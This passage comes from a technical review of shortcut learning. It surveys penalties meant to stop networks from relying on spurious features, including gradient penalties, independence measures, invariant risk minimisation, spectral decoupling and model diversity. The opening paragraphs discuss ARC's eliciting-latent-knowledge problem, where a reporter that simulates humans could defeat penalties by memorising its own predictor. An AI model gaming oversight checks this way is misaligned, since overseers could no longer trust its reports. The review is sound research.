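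As with the wave added to the shortcut, a model can satisfy a penalty by adding behaviour that leaves the answers that matter unchanged. ARC considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors, because a direct translator works only with the predictor it translates, while a human simulator would work with many. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other, which is easy if the predictor has a short description.

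These thought experiments are about the worst case, so they show that the penalties aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they would usually fail. ARC came to think that penalties on computation time give the direct translator a meaningful advantage, though not enough to solve the problem alone. It later held a contest for new proposals, one of which would require the reporter to be continuous. *ELK prize results* again groups the main proposals by the counterexamples to them.

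### A small model in place of a measure

A small bias-only model avoids the need to measure simplicity, because you can treat whatever it learns as simple. Its predictions also show which examples a simple pattern can solve, so training can adjust for those examples instead of penalizing the main model's overall complexity. Clark and colleagues' method, mixed capacity ensembles, is based on this idea.

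This approach assumes that the small model can learn the shortcut but not the core feature. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* claims that all shortcuts are simple. Clark and colleagues accept that some may be complex, but expect these to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. That is reasonable for small datasets, but with enough data, the networks in Marty and colleagues' experiments did learn the complex watermark shortcut.

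In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024) tested the assumption by training small models to predict the spurious feature and the core feature separately.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Small model's accuracy on it | Core feature | Small model's accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 100% | Digit below five or not | 86.6% |
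| Waterbirds | Background | 78.4% | Type of bird | 60.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 88.3% | Hair colour | 84.3% |

The assumption fits the first two datasets well. On CelebA, the two features are about equally hard, and the researchers' penalty, which is built around a small model, improved worst-group accuracy only a little. The test is sensible, but it needs labels for the spurious feature, so nobody can run it on a shortcut they haven't identified.

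The small model must also have the right capacity. For the waterbirds, Vasudeva and colleagues got the best results with a shallow convolutional network. They say a linear model was too weak to recognise the backgrounds, while larger networks could also learn about the birds. Clark and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their smaller model alone, then trained the main model to avoid its strategies. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to random guessing, probably because the smaller one had learned much more than the shortcut.

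*A too-good-to-be-true prior* shows why capacity matters. The researchers planted a shortcut in 30% of the training images and tried to identify them from how confidently a network classified each image. When the shortcut was a short coloured line, they sorted 91.5% of the images correctly with a very small network. With a full-sized network, they managed 70.0%, which is what you would get by assuming that no image contained the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees the right choice of small network.

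Even a well-chosen small model may learn that "How many" questions are answered with a number, and the main model may then fail to learn this. As a partial fix, Clark and colleagues suggest using the small model at test time to rule out answers to which it gives a very low probability, leaving the main model to choose among the rest. The threshold has to be very low, because otherwise the small model could also rule out correct answers that were rare in training.

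## Which penalties can be used when the shortcut is known?

A developer who knows the shortcut can penalise a model's reliance on it directly instead of measuring simplicity. The choice of penalty depends on whether the developer knows which pixels contain the shortcut, knows its value for each example, or has data from environments where its strength differs. None of these penalties measures exactly how much the model relies on the shortcut.

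### Penalties on input gradients

If a network ignores the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, its answer should stay the same when those pixels become slightly brighter or darker. The input gradient measures this by giving, for each pixel, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant:

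average loss + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)²

Here x_nd is pixel d of example n, and p_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. A_nd is 1 for pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others. The researchers also add a small ℓ2 penalty. They don't require large gradients in the relevant regions, because a confident model's gradients should often be small even for pixels that matter.

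The penalty was tested on Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, a network with two hidden layers got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty, and the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

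The penalty weight λ is hard to choose because held-out data usually contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large. Not every example needs a mask. In a test on tiny artificial images that could be classified by either of two rules, marking the pixels involved in the rule the network normally used, in about 5% of the images, was enough to make it use the other rule.

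A more serious problem is that the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a shortcut s is always +1 or −1, and a model's score is tanh(5s). The slope at both values is below 0.001, so the penalty is tiny, but changing s from +1 to −1 reverses the score. A model can therefore keep the penalty small by becoming flat around the training examples and steep between them.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

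max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The mask m marks the irrelevant inputs, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a change of limited size. If the gradient stays small throughout the neighbourhood, no change within it can affect the output much. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the researchers approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. They report about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods that use masks, and the method still worked when only 20% of the training examples had masks. But the neighbourhood must be large enough. In the tanh example, a search within 0.1 of the training values would find no slope above 0.003, while a search within 1 would find the steep part in the middle.

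Even a better gradient penalty may change a model's explanations more than its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut: a coloured square, a type of background or a colour tint over the whole picture. Penalties on the models' explanations raised the importance of the clothing in those explanations by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on versions of the pictures that showed only the clothing raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose λ using pictures with random shortcuts, which a developer would often lack, so gains in practice may be smaller.

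No method helped much against the tint, since masks can't separate features that share pixels. Outside images, a shortcut may be a separate input variable. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), on systems that grade learners' speech, describes gradient penalties as an option when the shortcut feature is an explicit input to the model. If the model can also infer the feature from its other inputs, a zero gradient for that variable doesn't rule out reliance on the shortcut.

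### Penalties on statistical dependence

A tint is not confined to one region of a picture, but a developer can still record each picture's tint as a variable Z. Training can then penalise any statistical dependence between Z and the network's internal representation or its predictions.

One way to do this is to train a second network, the adversary, to predict Z from the main network's representation. The main network minimises

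task loss − λ × adversary's loss

while the adversary minimises its own loss. The main network therefore gains by removing whatever the adversary uses. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, describe several earlier methods of this kind. The weakness is that an adversary can fail because it is too small or poorly trained, even though the representation still contains Z.

Kernel measures avoid the second network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of outputs with a similarity function k:

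MMD² = E k(u, u′) + E k(v, v′) − 2 E k(u, v)

where E denotes an average, u and u′ come from one set, and v and v′ from the other. If the two sets have the same distribution, outputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) applies a related idea to pairs of variables, and with suitable kernels it is zero exactly when they are independent.

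Veitch and colleagues use MMD to turn the two conditions described earlier into penalties. When Z is 0 or 1, the penalty for overall independence is

MMD(predictions when Z = 0, predictions when Z = 1)

The penalty for independence within each label computes the same quantity separately for the examples with each label and adds the results.

### Why the causal direction matters

In MultiNLI, the annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, and 20% of the others are. A model that is always right predicts "contradiction" four times as often when there is a negation word. Its predictions depend on Z, so the overall penalty raises its loss even though every answer is correct. If both kinds of hypothesis are equally common, a model that reduces the penalty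 to zero can be right at most 70% of the time.

To equalise its predictions, the model must also make different mistakes depending on whether there is a negation, which requires it to detect the negation. This may explain why the wrong penalty made a model more sensitive to sentiment in the earlier clothing experiment. The penalty within each label doesn't have this problem, because a perfect model predicts "contradiction" for every contradiction, with or without a negation.

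Applying a penalty within each label can harm a good model when the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Veitch and colleagues imagine that book reviews tend to be positive and that people who buy books vote more generously. Suppose a model judges only the quality of the writing, and quality is unrelated to sentiment. Overall, its predictions are independent of sentiment, as they should be. But among the reviews voted helpful, the negative ones are less likely to be about books, so they benefited less from generous voters and are probably better written on average. Quality and sentiment are therefore correlated within that label, and the penalty would push the model away from judging quality.

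The right penalty also depends on how the correlation arose. If it came from selecting the data by both label and sentiment, the penalty within each label can be right even when the text causes the label. A developer therefore needs to know the direction of causation and the source of the correlation, as well as Z.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on product reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about Z. The label was the star rating, which causes the text. Switching the altered words changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the penalty within each label, and at best 2.8% with the overall penalty. A strong overall penalty also reduced accuracy. On MultiNLI, with negation words as Z, the penalty within each label greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly reduced average accuracy, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. Even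 the right penalty can be too strong, because a model that gives the same answer to every input satisfies both conditions perfectly but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

A model can satisfy the right condition and still depend on Z. For example, changing Z could raise the prediction for half the examples and lower it for the other half, leaving the overall distribution of predictions unchanged. Veitch and colleagues consider this limitation unavoidable with ordinary data.

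### EnD and ReBias

EnD, the method of Tartaglione and colleagues, works on the similarities between internal representations. It scales each example's feature vector to length 1 and takes the dot product g of each pair, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The penalty is

α × (average |g| over pairs with the same Z) + β × (1 − average g over pairs with the same label but different Z)

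The first term pushes apart pictures that share, say, a background colour. The second pulls together pictures of the same digit on different colours.

Both terms need a record of Z for the training examples. ReBias, which *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) introduced, needs only a type of model that is good at detecting the shortcut and little else. If the shortcut is colour or texture, this can be a network that sees only small patches of the picture and so can't recognise large shapes. With f as the main model and g as the limited one, training alternates between two steps:

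- update f to lower loss(f) + λ × HSIC(f, g)
- update g to lower loss(g) − λ_g × HSIC(f, g)

The limited model is trained to solve the task and to match the main model as closely as possible, while the main model is trained to solve the task in a way that the limited one can't match. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a minimax game, and *RC2020 Report* (2021), a replication, sets out the same two updates for each batch of data.

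Tartaglione and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, each digit appeared on its assigned colour with the probability shown in the table. In the test, the colours were nearly unrelated to the digits.

| Training pictures with the assigned colour | Standard training | ReBias | EnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 93.9% |
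| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 83.7% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 52.3% |

EnD did best throughout, but it had the most information, since it was given the colour of every training picture. Its accuracy fell sharply as exceptions became rare. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so at 99.9% only about 60 have an unexpected colour. With no exceptions, the second term has no pairs to compare, and the first pushes apart pictures of the same digit even though the classifier has to group them together.

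EnD's penalty can also be small while the representation still contains the colour. Suppose the feature vectors for all red pictures share a component of 0.3 in one direction and are otherwise unrelated. The dot product of any two is then only 0.09, but a classifier could still read the colour from that component.

ReBias did slightly worse than standard training when colour indicated the digit 99.0% of the time. One possible reason is that its penalty encourages overall independence between the main model and the bias-only model. At that level of correlation, a model that recognises digits and a model that recognises colours will nearly always make the same prediction, so the penalty applies even if the main model ignores colour. Like other methods that use a bias-only model, ReBias also depends on the choice of that model. For example, a patch-based network can't represent a shortcut that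 involves the whole scene.

### Penalties on disagreement between environments

Environments allow a penalty that needs neither masks nor values of Z. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from the idea that the best way to use a core feature is the same everywhere. They split the network into a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it, and minimise the total loss under a constraint:

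w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment

For the CMNIST digits described earlier, the best classifier based on colour is 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The best classifier based on shape is the same in every environment, with 75% confidence.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace this with a penalty in three steps:

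1. They measure how far w is from the best classifier. The distance between the two sets of weights is a poor measure because it can jump suddenly just where the spurious feature disappears. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is smoother, and for a convex loss it is zero exactly when w is the best classifier.
2. They fix w. Otherwise, the network could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which can bring the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.
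3. They set w to the single number 1, having proved that this is enough when the whole model is linear. Φ then produces the prediction itself.

The result is the practical form of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), known as IRMv1:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (∂Rₑ(w × Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The penalty checks whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. It is therefore a test of whether the model is too confident or not confident enough.

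If a model relies on a single feature and produces scores of +a or −a with confidence c, the derivative under the logistic loss is a × (c − pₑ), where pₑ is how often the feature matches the label in environment e. A colour model with 85% confidence has a = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. Its derivative is +0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so its penalty, the sum of the squares, is 0.015. The shape model with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its total loss over the two environments is 0.28 higher. λ must therefore exceed about 19 for the shape model to have the lower sum of loss and weighted penalty.

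In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM raised accuracy on digits with reversed colours from 17.1% to 66.9%, close to the CMNIST result given earlier.

### When invariant risk minimisation fails

Fixing w at a single number loses part of the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two features. The core feature matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The squared loss in the test environment was 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the version that fixes w.

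The model behind the last figure is overconfident when the two features agree and underconfident when they disagree. In this example, these errors cancel in the penalty whatever the strength of the spurious correlation, so the penalty is zero even in the test environment, and adding environments would not expose the problem.

The original constraint can also fail. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with d spurious features whose averages differ between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best model based only on core features if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, a model can usually combine the spurious features in a way that looks equally reliable in every training environment, because each environment adds one equation to satisfy and there are at least as many features to adjust as equations. This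 model has a lower loss than the intended one, so IRM selects it. Ten spurious features would require at least eleven environments, and photographs may contain far more than ten such features.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on typical training inputs but behaves like a standard model elsewhere. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d grows. When the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong on about 97.5% of new examples. The same construction also works against related methods, such as penalising the variance of the loss between environments. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. It therefore rules out a general guarantee for IRM but doesn't show how often IRM fails in practice.

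Overfitting is a more ordinary way for the penalty to fail. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the IRMv1 penalty approaches zero as a model separates the training classes by a wider margin. In the formula above, a model that gets every training example right has pₑ = 1. With a = 10, the derivative is about −0.0005 in every environment, whether the model used the core feature or used the shortcut and memorised the exceptions. Lin and colleagues cite reports that IRM is less effective in large networks, largely because of overfitting. The penalty would have little effect on a model like the waterbird network, which fitted all its training pictures.

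### Environments that expose the shortcut

IRM also depends on how the developer divides the data. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two necessary conditions for groups constructed from knowledge of the shortcut. The first, falsity exposure, requires every part of the spurious information that helps predict the label to change its relation to the label between groups. If some part has the same relation in every group, the penalty treats it as a core feature, and the best model under the penalty will use it.

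When there are two shortcuts, dividing the data into groups can easily expose only one of them. Suppose the background of bird pictures predicts the label well and their tint predicts it somewhat less well. A developer might divide the pictures into a majority that a biased model gets right and a minority that it gets wrong. If that model relies on the background, the division exposes the background as a shortcut but can leave the tint equally informative in both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that in a simple case of this kind, the best model still relies on the weaker shortcut.

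The second condition, label balance, requires every group to have the same proportion of each label. When Chen and colleagues applied an existing grouping method to MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a core feature is four times as common with the first label as with the second. A model that sees this feature and chooses between those two labels should be 92% confident of the first label in one group and 40% confident in the other, so the penalty would discourage the model from using the feature.

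Giving some examples more weight can balance the labels, but exposing a missed shortcut requires dividing the data differently. Chen and colleagues divide it using the predictions of a reference model that relies on the shortcuts. They choose groups within which those predictions are unrelated to the label. Their guarantee holds only if the reference model captures all the spurious information.

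## Which penalties are used when the shortcut is unknown?

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no mask for it, no record of its value and no way to choose environments that expose it. The penalty must then target something measurable during training that often accompanies shortcut use, such as large weights, very confident predictions or agreement with a small model. These signs can also occur without shortcut use, so a penalty that helps on one dataset can have no effect or do harm on another.

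### Weight decay

Weight decay, an ℓ2 penalty on the parameters, is the most common penalty in neural network training. It uses the size of the weights as a stand-in for the unknown shortcut, and the evidence so far is discouraging. A strong ℓ2 penalty made Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird network much worse on its worst group. Shah and colleagues found that extreme simplicity bias persisted under both an ℓ2 penalty and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

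Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyzed how the strength of the penalty affects linear regression. Each input has a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which is correlated with the core part but adds no information about the label. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, like pasting a truck onto the blue background from a picture of a boat. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

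Without weight decay, and with more examples than input dimensions, this covariance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty gets stronger and eventually falls again, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output towards zero. You can see the same pattern with only two features. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9 and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, training minimises

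average of (core − a × core − b × spurious)² + λ(a² + b²)

| λ | Weight on the core feature (a) | Weight on the spurious feature (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A penalty on the sum of squared weights is smaller when similar features share the weight. Two weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

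Choosing the λ with the lowest in-distribution test loss, as is usual, doesn't solve this. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this λ lies in the range where reliance on the spurious part is still rising with λ, provided there are enough examples and the coordinates of the core part are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A blue background helps a model recognise boats as long as the test pictures also show boats on blue backgrounds.

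In their analysis, a spurious feature also has more influence if it is simpler, meaning that most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when whole backgrounds change colour together. When they evened out this variation (a step called whitening) in photographs of boats and trucks, the model relied less on the background.

Turning off weight decay does not fix the problem in neural networks either. Two-layer networks in the same study still relied on spurious features when λ was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a simplified network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. When this network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, even if its own λ is zero.

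### Gradient starvation

Another stand-in is confidence. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, let f(x) be the network's output before it becomes a probability, known as the logit. The margin m = y × f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and an example pulls its margin upwards with a force of

1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2 and about 0.007 when it is 5. An example the network already classifies confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to further learning.

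Suppose that a shortcut s and a core feature c both match the label in every example, but the shortcut is ten times as strong:

f = 10 × a × s + b × c

Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the shortcut's weight a ten times as fast as the core feature's weight b, and each unit of a has ten times the effect on the output. The shortcut therefore contributes 100 times as much to the margin as the core feature does. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut accounts for 4.95 of it and the core feature for 0.05, and the gradient has fallen to about 1/75 of its initial value, so further learning is slow. If the two features had been equally strong, the core feature would have contributed 2.5.

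In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) call a feature starved when strengthening another feature reduces the network's response to the first. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when the features differ in strength and examples contain a mixture of them. In one demonstration, separating two curved clusters of points required a curved boundary. Shifting the clusters slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, made a network ignore one of the two coordinates. Weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

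Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

Σᵢ [log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) × f(xᵢ)²]

With the penalty, the upward force on a margin m is 1/(1 + e^m) − λm. If λ = 0.1, this force reaches zero at a margin of about 1.6, where the network is 84% confident, and the penalty pulls larger margins back. The network therefore can't keep lowering its loss by growing more confident on examples that the shortcut already solves, but it can still lower it by learning features that help with the others.

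This penalty also removes an advantage that weight decay gives to strong features. In the formula for f, the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to add 1 to the output, so its weight decay penalty is 0.01, while the core feature needs a weight of 1 and has a penalty of 1. A penalty on the output is the same for both. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that for linear models, if the data are centred on zero, spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening the data and then applying ordinary weight decay.

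In the original experiments, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on handwritten digits whose colours were reversed in the test data. IRM, which needs environment labels, reached 67.1%. However, Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned all the methods on the test environment, so a developer who cannot do that should not count on similar accuracy.

The penalised network still used colour. When the digits were removed and only the colour was left, it followed the colour as often as the standard network did, but with much less confidence, so a digit's shape could outweigh the colour when a digit was present. The penalty only encourages the network to learn other features as well, which matters if the goal is to remove a feature for fairness.

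The penalty also needs examples in which the shortcut fails. In the formula where s and c always agree, the penalty would stop the margin at 1.6, but the shortcut would still supply 99% of the margin because the penalty depends only on the total. *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, by Teney and colleagues, reports a result consistent with this reasoning, from networks trained on collages of four small pictures, each enough to predict the label. With spectral decoupling, the networks still relied on the handwritten digit and performed at chance when only one of the other three pictures was informative.

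### Large margins and the cost of exceptions

Gradient starvation suggests that a network relies on the shortcut because it learns the core feature too late. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can rely more on the shortcut even when the core feature alone would be enough to predict the label and training continues until the loss is almost zero.

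In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate was the core feature, which always matched the label. Another was a shortcut, ten times as strong, which matched the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the shortcut for most training examples and used the noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. Both features were linear, so a simpler decision boundary does not explain why the model relied on the shortcut.

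This happens because, when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches the direction of the max-margin solution. That solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. A shortcut with strength 10 needs a weight of only 0.1, but then the exceptions have a margin of −1, and the model's other weights must raise each of those margins by 2.

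The model can get those 2 units from noise with small weights. With ten exceptions and 1,000 noise coordinates, it can set its noise weights to the sum of the exceptions' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label and by 0.002. Each pattern has a squared length of about 1,000, so this raises each exception's margin by about 2 and adds about 0.002² × 10 × 1,000 = 0.04 to the squared norm of the weights. The total squared norm is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. The noise patterns overlap by chance, so the model needs larger weights than this, but the squared norm can still stay well below 1 in an example of this size.

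Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is strong enough and its exceptions are rare enough. In their experiment, this happened in a model with fewer parameters than training examples, so the problem isn't limited to oversized models.

Their alternative is to encourage equal margins. A model that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas using a shortcut as well raises the margin of typical examples and lowers that of exceptions. In their linear setting, with more examples than coordinates, any model with equal positive margins on all the training data must rely on the core feature alone.

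They tested four losses that stop falling once the margin is large enough. One is spectral decoupling. They explain its effect through the margin because their linear example doesn't meet the conditions of Pezeshki and colleagues' original theory. The second adds the penalty λ log(1 + f²), which is gentler than spectral decoupling's. The "damped" loss multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The "stitched" loss equals the logistic loss up to a threshold u and then mirrors it, so a margin above u gets the same loss as one equally far below u.

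The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The number before each slash is for models tuned with group labels in the validation data, and the number after it is for models tuned without them. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups.

| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
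| Standard | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Damped | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Stitched | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, both with and without group labels. The comparison without labels is more relevant when the shortcut is unknown. Ordinary validation can work here because, if the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does not, a model has to rely on the core feature to get the highest validation accuracy.

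Much of the gain first reported for spectral decoupling on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, may reflect a weak baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues reported a rise in worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, using a version of the penalty with four settings tuned for worst-group accuracy. Puli and colleagues got a similar 81.4% with spectral decoupling, but their standard model reached 72.8% after they tuned its learning rate and weight decay.

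Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay could change worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 20 percentage points. The better model used larger values of both, and its loss was similar on typical examples and exceptions. They suggest that these settings keep margins from growing by making training less stable. If so, weight decay can help control margins, which may be why it sometimes helps against shortcuts despite the result on linear regression.

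Unequal margins are a misleading stand-in in at least three cases:

- If a shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, a model that relies on it also has equal margins.
- If some labels are wrong or ambiguous, a model that uses only the core feature gets those examples wrong, and equalising the margins would require memorising them.
- If the model has more parameters than there are examples, it can give the exceptions the same margin as the rest by memorising them. Puli and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, and they rely on weight decay to choose among the possible solutions.

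### Reconstructing the features

A network can also rely more on a feature because many of its units duplicate it. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on coloured digits and examined the 32 units just before its output. Of these, 26 closely followed colour and four closely followed shape, although shape predicted the label better. If nine units carry one feature and a single unit carries an equally predictive one, a max-margin output layer gives all ten the same weight, so the duplicated feature has nine times as much influence.

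Their penalty measures how badly a second, usually simple, function reconstructs these units from the network's output. An output based only on colour contains too little information to recover the shape, so the output layer has to use both colour and shape to keep the penalty low. On ten-class collages of a digit and a photograph, the full procedure raised accuracy based on the photograph alone from 51.9% to 68.1%.

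Because the penalty uses lost information as a proxy, a network can lower it by learning less information in the first place. If the penalty applied to the whole network from the start, every unit could learn the same simple feature, which would be easy to reconstruct. Addepalli and colleagues therefore train the network normally, retrain only the output layer with the penalty, and then freeze that layer while they adjust the rest. On DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, this raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more direct penalty on correlations between units, also to make them learn different features.

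### Moving away from a simple model

The penalty of Vasudeva and colleagues uses agreement with a simple model as its stand-in. They first train a simple model S on the task, and then train the main model M to minimise

average loss + λ × I(M; S | Y)

The last term is the conditional mutual information between the two models' predictions, which is how much one prediction reveals about the other once you know the label Y. Unlike the limited model in ReBias, S stays fixed while the main model trains.

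Conditioning on the label matters because two accurate models agree on most examples even if they use different features. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and S predicts from the background, which matches the label for 95% of each kind.

| Main model | Mutual information with S | Conditional mutual information with S |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, using the bird | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
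| Copies the simple model | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |

Penalising plain mutual information would penalise the first model for its correct predictions, whereas penalising conditional mutual information affects only the copy, which repeats the simple model's mistakes.

Vasudeva and colleagues checked that simple models rely on the shortcut when trained on the real task. On coloured digits, a linear model was right 84.9% of the time in training and 10.7% in a test where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A shallow network's accuracy on waterbird images fell from 93.3% in training to 54.9% in a test where the background was uninformative. Both results are close to what a model would get by following only the spurious feature. The penalty improved worst-group accuracy on the waterbird images even when the "simple" model was a large pretrained network.

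Agreement with the simple model is a misleading measure of shortcut use if that model has also learned part of the core feature, which is the risk on CelebA described earlier. The penalty can also miss a shortcut because conditional mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about either prediction once you know the label. If the shortcut has no exceptions, the simple model's predictions match the labels exactly, and the penalty is zero even for a main model that copies it. The penalty is also near zero if the main model has memorised every training label with near certainty, so the penalty must influence training before the network fits all the exceptions.

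### Training many different models

All the penalties above bet on one kind of solution. Teney and colleagues instead train a collection of models on the same data and penalise them for being alike. For models g₁, g₂ and so on, which usually share most of their layers, they minimise

Σᵢ loss(gᵢ) + λ × Σ over pairs i ≠ j, Σ over examples k of ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the input the models receive for example k, and ∇gᵢ(hₖ) measures how model i's highest class score responds to small changes in that input. The dot product is large when two models respond to the same changes, and zero when one responds only to the digit in a collage and the other only to the photograph. All the models must fit the training examples, so they agree there, but different gradients make their predictions diverge on inputs further away.

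This worked on the four-part collages where spectral decoupling had failed. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection on test sets where only one part of the collage was informative. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained with only that part informative, which shows what the architecture could achieve.

| Informative part | 32 ordinary models | 96 models with the diversity penalty | Trained on that part |
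|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Gains were smaller on more natural pictures. In Biased Activity Recognition, the training pictures show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test pictures show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models reached 67.1% accuracy with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it. Spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests whether models recognise objects in an unfamiliar visual style, the diversity penalty raised the best model's average accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%.

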